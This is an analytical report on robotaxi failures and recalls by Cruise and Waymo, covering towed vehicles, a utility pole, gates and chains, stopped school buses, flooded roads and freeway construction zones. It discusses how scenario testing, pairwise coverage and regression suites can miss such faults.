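Cruise had recalled software for a similar fault eight months before the Phoenix collisions. On March 23, 2023, one of its driverless cars ran into the back of a San Francisco articulated bus, which has a flexible joint between its front and rear sections. Cruise wrote in its filing that the error occurred only when the car first saw both sections, the rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. The ADS predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late,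 although the rear section was visibly slowing. With a simpler model that treated the bus as one rigid block, the car would probably have braked sooner.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* described the bus's behavior as "reasonable and predictable" and said Cruise's cars met such buses every day. It also called the problem "exceptionally rare", because in simulation similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. Both descriptions can be true because following a bus was an everyday scenario, while the collision depended on exact positions, speeds and timing. "Untested combination" is the best label, though Cruise did not publish which bus scenarios it had tested.

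A software release on January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the fault. Encounters with buses before that release were therefore weak evidence about the version on the road in March. A developer has to retest its catalogue of scenarios whenever it changes the software.

Cruise's filing was public by April 2023. An engineer at another company could have read it as a warning only about buses whose front section disappears from view, or as a warning about any software that assumes the back of a linked vehicle will follow the front. The broader reading would have been a reason to test badly aligned tows.

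On May 13, 2024, after Waymo's fix, someone filmed a Waymo car in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists the video among 31 incidents it wanted Waymo to explain. In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how the system handles objects that are normally stationary but appear to be moving, such as those on a trailer. The problem came back within five months of the fix if the scenario is defined broadly as an unusual load on tow, but the tree was a new case if the scenario is defined narrowly as a towed vehicle out of line with its tow truck. Koopman favors an explanation that applies under either definition. He told ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?* that a system trained on examples often has "false confidence" when it meets something unlike any of them.

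### Four conditions and a utility pole

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The weather was clear and the car was pulling over at 8 mph, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-7794* (2024). NHTSA added the crash to an investigation in which it was already concerned about collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

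In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, the company listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
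4. No other object stood near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

Waymo's filing does not define the damage score, but judging by its name and use, it appears to estimate how much harm hitting an object would cause. A robotaxi needs some estimate like this to avoid braking hard for every plastic bag, but a utility pole should not get a low score in any location.

The other three conditions explain how such an error could go unnoticed, because the pole's score matters only when all three are met. If the map has a hard edge beside the pole, the car stays clear of the pole whatever its score. The car also stays clear if it is avoiding a trash bin next to the pole or driving straight down the middle of the alley.

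The four conditions were also not fully independent. In an alley with no curb, poles are more likely to stand on the paved surface, and a mapmaker might draw no edge. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities would therefore underestimate how likely the crash was.

Koopman asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have survived peer review, simulation and road testing until a crash exposed it. Waymo has not answered publicly. The answer depends partly on where the score came from. If staff had assigned it to all utility poles, as Koopman guesses, someone reviewing a list of object types should have caught it. If a machine-learning model had misjudged this pole but scored most others correctly, a review would probably have missed the error, and engineers would have needed to check the scores of a large sample of poles to find it. In either case, engineers could have tested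 the score directly, without waiting for a scenario where the car hit something.

Koopman sees no map error, since the alley was drivable right up to the pole, and considers the map update a workaround. But Waymo wrote that the update would ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles by including a hard road edge. That wording suggests that the company already had a specification for this situation and that its map of the alley did not meet it. Cruise's car had also dragged the pedestrian during a pullover, after a map error about the edge of a lane.

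### How complete pairwise coverage can miss the pole

Engineers often cannot test every combination of conditions, so they may test every pair instead. A catalogue of ten yes-or-no conditions contains 45 pairs, and each pair can take four values (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), which makes 180 two-way combinations. The same catalogue contains 210 sets of four conditions, each with 16 possible values, which makes 3,360 four-way combinations.

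Each test sets all ten conditions at once and so covers 45 pairs, and six well-chosen tests can cover all 180. But six tests can include at most six of the 16 arrangements of any particular four conditions, so they may easily leave out the one that causes a crash.

The table shows five tests of the four conditions in the pole collision. "Yes" means that the condition needed for the crash is present.

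| Test | No hard edge on map | Low damage score | Pole in intended path | Nothing else nearby to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so pairwise coverage is 100%, but no row has a yes in all four columns. By Waymo's account of the defect, a car with the faulty software would pass all five tests and still hit the pole in the alley. Waymo has not said whether it measures coverage by pairs, so this example shows only that full pairwise coverage can miss a defect, not how the company tested its software.

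More thorough testing would help in this small example, since 24 well-chosen tests can cover all 3,360 four-way combinations. But real conditions such as speed and distance have many more than two values, and nobody knows beforehand whether the next crash will require more than four conditions.

A harder problem is deciding which conditions to list. The damage score and the missing edge were in Waymo's software and map, not in the alley. A catalogue built from the operational design domain and a list of required maneuvers, as Shinde and his co-authors proposed, would include alleys, poles and pullovers. It would not include a pole that the software rates as harmless to hit, because engineers would have to find that fault before they could think to list it.

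### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

When NHTSA opened its investigation on May 13, 2024, it had reports of 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, and it cited gates and chains among the things the cars had hit. Ten days later it asked Waymo about seven collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more between February and December 2024.

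Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and attributes their collisions with barriers to either how the automated driving system detected the barrier or how it responded after detecting it. Waymo wrote that its internal safety processes had "previously identified" these collisions as "an area for improvement", and that updates were in progress when NHTSA began its inquiry. The updates culminated in a release on November 7, 2024, which reached the whole fleet by December 26. Waymo wrote that this release had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

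Collisions with gates and chains continued after the release. Waymo's *Report 30270-11297* (2025) describes a car that hit a chain at 5 mph across a parking lot entrance in Phoenix in April 2025. Waymo learned of the damage to the chain only in late June, so a count of known collisions may be too low. In July, a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-11467* (2025). The car had evidently detected the barrier, so the fault was in its response. Waymo's *Report 30270-11805* (2025) records another chain collision in Austin in September.

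These cases do not refute Waymo's claim of a large reduction, because the fleet was driving much more. Mileage figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) add up to about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, or roughly 760,000 a week. The later figure of two million a week is more than twice that. NHTSA also raised its threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025, so counts from before and after the change are hard to compare.

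Here too, whether a collision counts as a recurrence depends on how it is described. Waymo's *Report 30270-10863* (2025) describes a car in Chandler that drove through an open gate in May 2025 and struck the raised track underneath it. A month later, another Waymo car did the same thing in Chandler (*Report 30270-11174*, 2025). Both cars hit part of a gate, but neither hit a barrier across the road, the kind of collision the recall was about.

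### The five questions for each recall

| | Towed pickup | Utility pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did documents name it beforehand? | Only broadly: Cruise's 2023 filing described a similar prediction fault | Apparently yes: Waymo's map specifications | Yes: Waymo's internal safety processes |
| Had the fleet met it before? | No earlier collision disclosed | Not disclosed for this arrangement | Yes, repeatedly from December 2022 |
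| Did the car detect the decisive feature? | It tracked the pickup but mispredicted its motion | It detected the pole but not the danger of hitting it | In some cases |
| Which step erred? | Prediction | Scoring and the map | Detection in some cases, response in others |
| What did the remedy change? | Software | Software and the map | Software |

In its crash reports on the pickup, the pole and the later chain collisions in Phoenix and Austin, Waymo recorded that the cars were inside their operational design domain. None of the three remedies changed where the cars may drive. Waymo evidently thought its system should handle all of these situations.

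Of the three, the towed pickup was the most plausibly unmodeled scenario, but only if it is described narrowly. The pole collision was a known scenario handled badly. Waymo may not have tested the full combination of conditions, but the pole's low damage score was wrong regardless of the other conditions. Collisions with gates and chains were a known scenario under any description, at the latest once Waymo's safety staff had identified the problem.

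A reasonable way to decide whether a crash involved a new situation is to group situations by the response they require. Otherwise, a developer could describe each crash narrowly enough to call it new, and a critic could describe them all broadly enough to call none of them new. All badly aligned tows belong together if the right response is to stay out of the space they occupy, whichever way their wheels point. A chain and a closed gate belong together for the same reason, but an open gate with a raised track does not belong with them, since the car may need only to slow down or choose another entrance. Under this rule, the pickup was a known type of situation, though Waymo had probably not tested that arrangement.

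### Neglect or ordinary ranking

Waymo released fixes nine days after the pickup collisions and eight days after the pole collision. The release that it credits with reducing collisions with gates and chains came 23 months after the first such collision that NHTSA cited. Either these barriers were harder to handle, or Waymo considered them less urgent.

Ranking risks by severity is normal practice, and Waymo had said that it did so. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) lists the potential severity of a conflict as one of the dimensions along which Waymo sets its criteria for acceptable behavior. A company with limited engineering time should work on collisions that could kill pedestrians before scratched bumpers in parking lots. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury. The barriers are also technically awkward to handle, since a chain is thin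 and hangs in the air, and a gate may open as the car approaches.

Teoh and his co-authors estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police than human drivers in the same areas. But that figure is of little use for judging collisions with gates and chains, because they left out incidents on private property such as parking lots and did not count being struck by a parking gate arm as a crash.

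The argument for neglect is that the collisions kept happening and might have indicated other risks. Sixteen collisions over two years are a pattern, and NHTSA noted that several of the incidents under investigation had happened near pedestrians and other road users. The collisions were minor partly because of where the chains happened to hang. In December 2025 a Waymo car traveling at 25 mph in San Francisco hit a fallen utility line hanging in its lane, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-13514*. In April 2026 another car slowed and steered left for a fallen line but still hit it, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-14828* (2026). Waymo has not said whether these failures share a cause with the chain collisions, and they involved later software. Still, how severe a failure seems to engineers depends on how they describe it. "A chain at a parking lot entrance" looks like a minor risk, while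 "a thin object hanging across the car's path" includes power lines at street speed.

Waymo knew of this scenario and fixed it slowly, probably because it ranked the risk low. On the public evidence, "neglect" is too strong a word, since Waymo had identified the problem and was working on it before NHTSA asked. Whether ranking the risk low was reasonable depends on when Waymo first identified the problem and how severe it thought such a collision could be, and it has published neither. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and barrier recalls and its own analysis of the data. By then the agency had reviewed 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

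## Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026). The bus shows flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. During the 2025–26 school year, driverless Waymo cars passed such buses about 30 times in Austin and Atlanta alone, according to the two school districts' records. This is the clearest example of a known scenario among the well-documented robotaxi failures, because the rule is in state law, the signals are meant to be conspicuous, and many of the cars had already slowed or stopped before they drove on.

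NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on October 17, 2025, after a news report about a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta on September 22. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued along the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. The agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving.

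### A rule against blocking buses

Waymo gave its explanation on December 10, 2025, in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault developed in four steps:

1. Waymo had designed the ADS to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses.
2. The software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do.
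3. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes calculated, while yielding to a stopped school bus, that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The first two steps are reasonable, because cities had complained about robotaxis that obstructed buses and emergency crews, and developers routinely revise their prediction software. The mistake was to give the rule about blocking priority over the duty to stay stopped. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus cannot leave until its driver has closed the door and switched off the signals, so a car does not help it by moving sooner. An ambulance stuck behind the robotaxi would be a harder case, but Waymo did not report one.

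With Waymo's remedy, the ADS no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over remaining stationary for a school bus with active signals. Waymo did not report undoing the change to prediction. The wrong priority was therefore probably in the software before August, but caused little trouble because the ADS rarely calculated that it was blocking a stopped school bus. In ISO 21448's terms, the wrong priority was a functional insufficiency, and the new predictions made it much easier to trigger. Conflicts between priorities also contributed to Waymo's later failures on freeways.

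### A regression, and how a test could have caught it

Engineers call this kind of fault a regression, meaning a new release breaks something an earlier release did correctly. Cruise's collision with an articulated bus in 2023 also followed a new release. The usual safeguard is a regression suite, a set of tests the developer reruns on every new release.

Waymo had put the August release on most of its fleet by mid-September. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's monitoring detected this event, the first that the company later traced to the fault. (The Atlanta event happened on the same day, but that car stopped, and Waymo has not said whether the two are the same event.) In October, engineers studying a rise in the rate of such events found the cause. A Waymo safety committee decided on October 30 to issue a hotfix,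 an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated from September 25 to November 14.

Waymo began the fix 44 days after the first known event, compared with nine days for the towed pickup and eight for the utility pole. Reinstalling the previous release is often a faster way to fix a regression. Waymo did not discuss that option in its filing, and it was not necessarily safer, because it might have restored other faults that the August release had corrected.

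A regression suite could easily include a stopped school bus and still miss this fault. The August release would have passed a simulation that ended once the car had stopped. To catch it, the test has to run until the bus retracts its arm, and fail the car if it starts moving again before then.

The test also has to count the violation itself as a failure. In the collision avoidance program that Kusano and colleagues described, Waymo counts collisions and likely serious injuries. A car that drives past a stopped school bus on an otherwise empty road hits nobody, so it would pass the test. One of Waymo's other tests may cover this law, but the company has not published it.

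Engineers would also need to test the new prediction software together with the rest of the ADS. The new method may well have predicted most road users better than the old one when tested alone, but the fault appeared only when a prediction about a bus fed into the rule about blocking. Recordings from the previous school year would have been useful, because a car that had waited correctly for a bus would have recorded the scene in which the new software might decide to move.

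Testing can also miss a rare fault if there are too few runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the fault appeared in one in 1,000 bus encounters. Ten scripted scenarios would then have about a 99% chance (0.999¹⁰) of all passing, and engineers would need about 3,000 varied encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters every week, Education Week reported. At that rate, Waymo would collect enough recordings within weeks during term time. However, engineers probably did much of their work on the August release over the summer, when few school buses run, so new road tests would have given them little warning.

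Engineers could test this more directly, and with far fewer runs, by feeding the ADS a false prediction that it is blocking the bus and checking that the car stays stopped. This test would probably have revealed the wrong order of priority even before August, while the old prediction software still masked it.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked whether the problem was old or new. He argued that if it was new, different software drove Waymo's earlier miles, so they did not predict how the current version would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing supports this argument for the recalled fault, which gives developers a reason to renew their safety evidence with each release.

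### Passes that the recall does not explain

The recall accounts for only part of what happened in Austin. The school district there has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent to Waymo on November 20, reports 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo linked 12 citations across all cities to the fault, so at least seven of the Austin passes are unexplained, unless some never led to a citation.

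Some of the violations may also have happened too early for the August release to have caused them. The 19 videos run from August 19, the first day of school, to November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Most of Waymo's fleet did not have the August release until mid-September, so any car that passed a bus in the first weeks of term was probably running older software. Waymo also said its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing, which implies that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before.

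The cars' behavior also varied. Waymo said the recalled fault affected cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told Ekbatani that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. Koopman says many of the videos show a car neither stopping nor visibly slowing. Waymo's explanation fits the cars that stopped briefly and then drove on, but it fits poorly with those that passed without slowing, which suggests that the ADS had not recognized the bus or its signals.

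Waymo's response suggests it also suspected a recognition problem. The company worked with the district to collect data on how different buses' lights look, which it would have had little reason to do if the order of priority had been the only fault. In early December, it brought two cars to a district parking lot and tested them for four hours around seven buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed the test.

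Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but they were the same fix. In the recall, Waymo formally reported the update it had already installed. The district also complained that five passes came after November 5, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. That assurance was premature, because Waymo was still installing the hotfix until November 17, and some of the five cars may not have received it. In one of the five cases, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

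### The remote assistant's answer on January 12

The best documented pass after the fix happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The NTSB described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way, to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out.

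An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

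This pass had a different immediate cause from the recalled ones. The Waymo car was on the other side of the road, where it could hardly have been blocking the bus, and the NTSB did not mention any calculation that it was. The ADS stopped correctly and requested the right information, but the agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see or how long the agent had to reply. It has not determined a probable cause either, despite School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

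The agent's mistake is only part of the explanation, because Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past the bus. A mistaken "No" sends a car past children, which is far worse than the delay to an empty taxi that a mistaken "Yes" causes. Waymo could have required a second opinion, or made the car wait until the bus moved off. NHTSA had already asked, in its December 3 *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what criteria the ADS and remote assistance used to decide whether a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus. In the Cruise dragging, the car moved before remote staff could advise it, whereas here the car waited for advice that wrongly sent it past the bus.

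In both kinds of pass, other information overrode a stop arm that was in plain view. In one kind it was a prediction that the car was blocking the bus, and in the other it was an agent's reply. A rule that the car must never move while a stop arm is out would have prevented the recalled passes, provided the ADS had recognized the arm. It might not have prevented the January 12 pass, because the ADS was unsure whether the signals were active.

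### NHTSA's recall query

Austin's records suggest that Waymo's cars improved after the fix but were still not reliable. The school district had counted 19 passes of stopped buses by mid-November, about 1.5 a week, and 24 by mid-January. The NTSB also lists a pass on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March. That is six more cases in about 16 weeks, including school holidays, or one every two to three weeks.

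On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency's summary lists eight citations from Austin but treats the total as confidential. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

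A majority after the fix does not mean that the cars got worse, because that period was much longer than the roughly two months when the faulty release was in wide use. But NHTSA must have used more than the Austin cases alone, since 19 of those 25 came before November 17. It may have included some incidents from Waymo's own records.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a witness. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car.

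The public evidence does not establish a single cause for the later incidents. The January 12 pass had a different cause from the one Waymo gave in the recall. For the others, investigators have not said whether the old priority fault remained, the automated driving system failed to recognize the bus's signals, or remote staff gave wrong answers.

### The five questions

| | Recalled events, September to November 2025 | January 12, 2026 |
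|---|---|---|
| Did documents name it beforehand? | Yes: state law | Yes: state law and Waymo's own recall filing |
| Had the fleet met it before? | Yes, routinely | Yes, routinely |
| Did the car detect the decisive feature? | Yes, by Waymo's account: it was yielding to the bus | Partly: it stopped but did not confirm that the signals were active |
| Which step erred? | Priority between rules, after a change in prediction | Remote advice, and the weight the system gave it |
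| What did the remedy change? | Software | Not disclosed |

Grouped by the response they require, the recalled events were a known scenario handled badly. A car that encounters a stopped school bus must stop and stay stopped until the signals are off. The same rule applies if a developer describes these events more narrowly, as encounters in which the ADS calculates that it is blocking the bus, even though Waymo may never have tested that combination. The cars that never slowed belong in the same group, although nobody has publicly explained which step failed.

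### What the comparison with human drivers excuses

Waymo has a serious defense, since none of the recalled events led to a collision. The company wrote that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. It told an Austin television station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses. Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 had human drivers.

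The lack of collisions is reassuring but weak evidence by itself. Even if the true chance of hitting someone were 11% per pass, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 25 passes. The actual risk is almost certainly much lower, judging by Waymo's wider record with pedestrians, but that record comes mostly from ordinary streets, where children are less likely to step out from behind a bus.

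It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do. Peña said he was confident that they were "superior to human drivers" around school buses. Koopman estimates that they do worse, comparing 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12%, with roughly 1% of the area's human drivers. His comparison exaggerates the difference because robotaxis drive much more. NHTSA's estimates of 2,000 cars and two million miles a week work out to about 1,000 miles per car each week, several times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for mileage would shrink the gap considerably but might not close it.

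The right measure is the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each of its cars had encountered one. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers make such passes before deciding on the recall, but Waymo did not include those rates in its filing.

Even a favorable violation rate would not fully excuse Waymo. Most human drivers change their behavior after a ticket. An Austin police official said that about 98% of those ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo paid each of its 25 tickets on time, so it knew about the violations. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is somewhat unfair because it answers for about 200 cars, but it can also correct all of them at once, which makes repeated violations harder to excuse.

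The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In a November 24 email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but would not suspend service, because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

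Koopman argues that Waymo should have taken stopped school buses out of its operational design domain until it had a proven fix. Waymo could have done this without shutting down for eight hours a day, for example by routing cars away from scheduled bus stops or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. Waymo's average safety record does not rebut this proposal, because its cars could have kept most of their benefits while avoiding the one situation they were handling badly.

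Waymo's best reply would be that pausing its robotaxis sends passengers into human-driven cars, which also pass stopped school buses. If Waymo's cars did so less often, a pause could have put more children at risk. This argument depends on how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each pass a stopped bus when they encounter one, and Waymo has not published either rate.

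## Waymo robotaxis on flooded roads and in closed freeway lanes

Koopman had urged Waymo to remove stopped school buses from its operational design domain (ODD). Waymo did not, but in 2026 it narrowed the ODD because of two other hazards, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. Driver's handbooks cover both hazards, with instructions not to drive into water of unknown depth or enter lanes behind a row of cones. Waymo fixed the software for closed freeway lanes in June, but its cars were entering them again by October.

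### Detecting a flood and driving into it

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Its automated driving system detected water that the car might not be able to cross. The car slowed but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo wrote that on "higher speed roadways" its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

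Waymo had built a detector for impassable water, so it knew its cars might encounter this scenario. The software detected the water correctly but responded wrongly. Similarly, in the Phoenix utility pole collision, the ADS detected the pole but gave it a low damage score.

Slowing down is the right response to a puddle because a slower car is less likely to skid, but it does not make deep water safe to drive through. It does shorten the stopping distance. With moderate braking of 3 m/s², a car needs about 175 feet to stop from 40 mph and about 45 feet from 20 mph. Waymo did not report how far ahead the car detected the water or how much it slowed, so outsiders cannot check whether it had room to stop. Waymo's statement that the car "proceeded at reduced speed" suggests that it had enough room.

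Waymo did not explain why the fault appeared only on faster roads, but a simple calculation with invented numbers suggests a reason. Suppose that driving into impassable water is 500 times as bad as stopping on a quiet street for water that turns out to be shallow. The car should then stop whenever it estimates the chance of impassable water at more than 0.2%. Stopping is more dangerous on a fast road, where another driver may hit the car from behind. If an unnecessary stop there is 25 times as bad as on a quiet street, the threshold rises to 5%. Engineers who overestimated the danger of stopping, or underestimated the danger of the water, would produce a car that stops on quiet streets but keeps driving on faster roads. Waymo may not have programmed the choice this way.

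### Narrowing the operational design domain

On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. The filing refers to excluding "additional operating conditions", so Waymo had evidently set some such limits before and found them too loose.

The main advantage of tightening the limits is speed. Waymo applied the change to every affected car within a day, whereas its school bus fix took weeks. The change also left the driving software alone, so there was little risk of a regression like the one that caused the school bus recall.

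In the formula for overall risk, narrowing the ODD reduces p_i, the share of encounters that involve a flooded road, but doesn't change r_i, the chance of failure in each one. If the new limits prevented 95% of encounters with flooded roads, they would cut this part of the risk by 95%. But they can prevent encounters only with floods that someone can predict. A weather control may keep cars off a low road during a storm, but it gives no warning of a burst water main or a blocked drain, so safety in those floods still depends on the response that failed in April.

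Narrowing the ODD can also make a coverage figure misleading. If a developer derives its scenario catalogue from the ODD, removing a condition from the ODD may remove it from the catalogue too. Coverage then stays the same or rises without any new tests, even though the car can still encounter the condition if the forecast is wrong. A careful developer would therefore keep flooded roads in the catalogue and require the car to stop for them.

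Waymo told NHTSA in May that it was developing a final remedy. NHTSA replied in a May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and had to describe one in an amended report. A lasting repair for this kind of fault would have to make the car stop when it detects water it may not be able to cross.

### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

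Waymo added freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It kept the restrictions until Waymo had introduced measures including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

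Waymo describes the Phoenix construction zones as "pre-planned", so it could in principle have obtained the closure schedule and routed its cars elsewhere. The cars also missed the signs at the ramps. Either the schedule or the signs would have been enough to keep them out.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction. They were already on the freeway and drove between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it, so a measure aimed at closed ramps would not have stopped them. That may be why the April measures did not help. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and on June 8 its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

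The thirteen entries happened on only three days. Waymo did not report how many separate construction sites were involved, but if one car fails to recognize a closure, the next car is likely to miss it too, as the second collision with the towed pickup in Phoenix suggested. If several cars entered the same site, Waymo could have prevented most of the entries by closing that stretch to the fleet after the first. Someone would have had to notice the first entry quickly, because a car cannot report a construction zone it does not recognize.

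### Two causes in one filing

Waymo said in the filing that the ADS wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone "and/or" did not recognize the zone. The two faults call for different tests and repairs.

| | Wrong priority | Failure to recognize the zone |
|---|---|---|
| What the car's records would contain | The software marked the lane as closed before the car entered it | The software treated the lane as open |
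| Test that would reveal the fault | A closed lane plus a second hazard, such as a truck braking ahead | Many layouts of cones, signs and lighting |
| Repair that would help | Ranking closed lanes above most other hazards | Better detection, or advance data on closures |
| Repair that would not help | Better detection | A new ranking |

If the ADS prioritizes the wrong hazard, it can choose a bad maneuver even when it has the information it needs. Waymo did not name the other hazards, but a plausible example is a vehicle stopping suddenly ahead. The ADS might steer around it through a gap between the cones, although braking behind the vehicle would be safer. Software may be especially likely to undervalue cones because hitting one does little damage. Cones matter because of the workers and machinery behind them, so a system that ranks objects mainly by the harm of a collision would rank cones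 too low.

A test that contains only a closed lane would not reveal this fault, because the car would recognize the closure and stay out. Engineers would find the fault only if the test also gave the car a reason to leave the open lane.

A failure to recognize the zone is a fault in perception or in how the software interprets what it perceives. The ADS may well detect every cone and still fail to identify the row as a lane closure. Changing the order of priority would not help, because the software would not have identified a closed lane to prioritize.

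Waymo's "and/or" does not specify how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each fault, or whether some had both. The company presumably knows from its records. The fault in Phoenix is clearer because Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs.

Driving "at speed" inside the zone is a further problem, and either fault could cause it. In May, a Waymo car carrying a couple in San Francisco accelerated through a construction zone with police in pursuit, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). A car that enters a closed lane by mistake can still slow down and get help, so engineers need to test how it behaves inside a closed lane as well as whether it stays out.

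### The June repair

Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. The update addressed both stated causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and expanded what remote assistance can do if a car enters one. Waymo began resuming freeway service on June 25, 37 days after the second restriction.

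Most of these improvements depend on the first. The new ranking, the lower speed and the better response to emergency vehicles take effect only if the ADS detects that it may be near or inside a construction zone. They therefore provide much less protection than the same number of independent safeguards would. The main exception is advance information about closures, which covers only planned ones.

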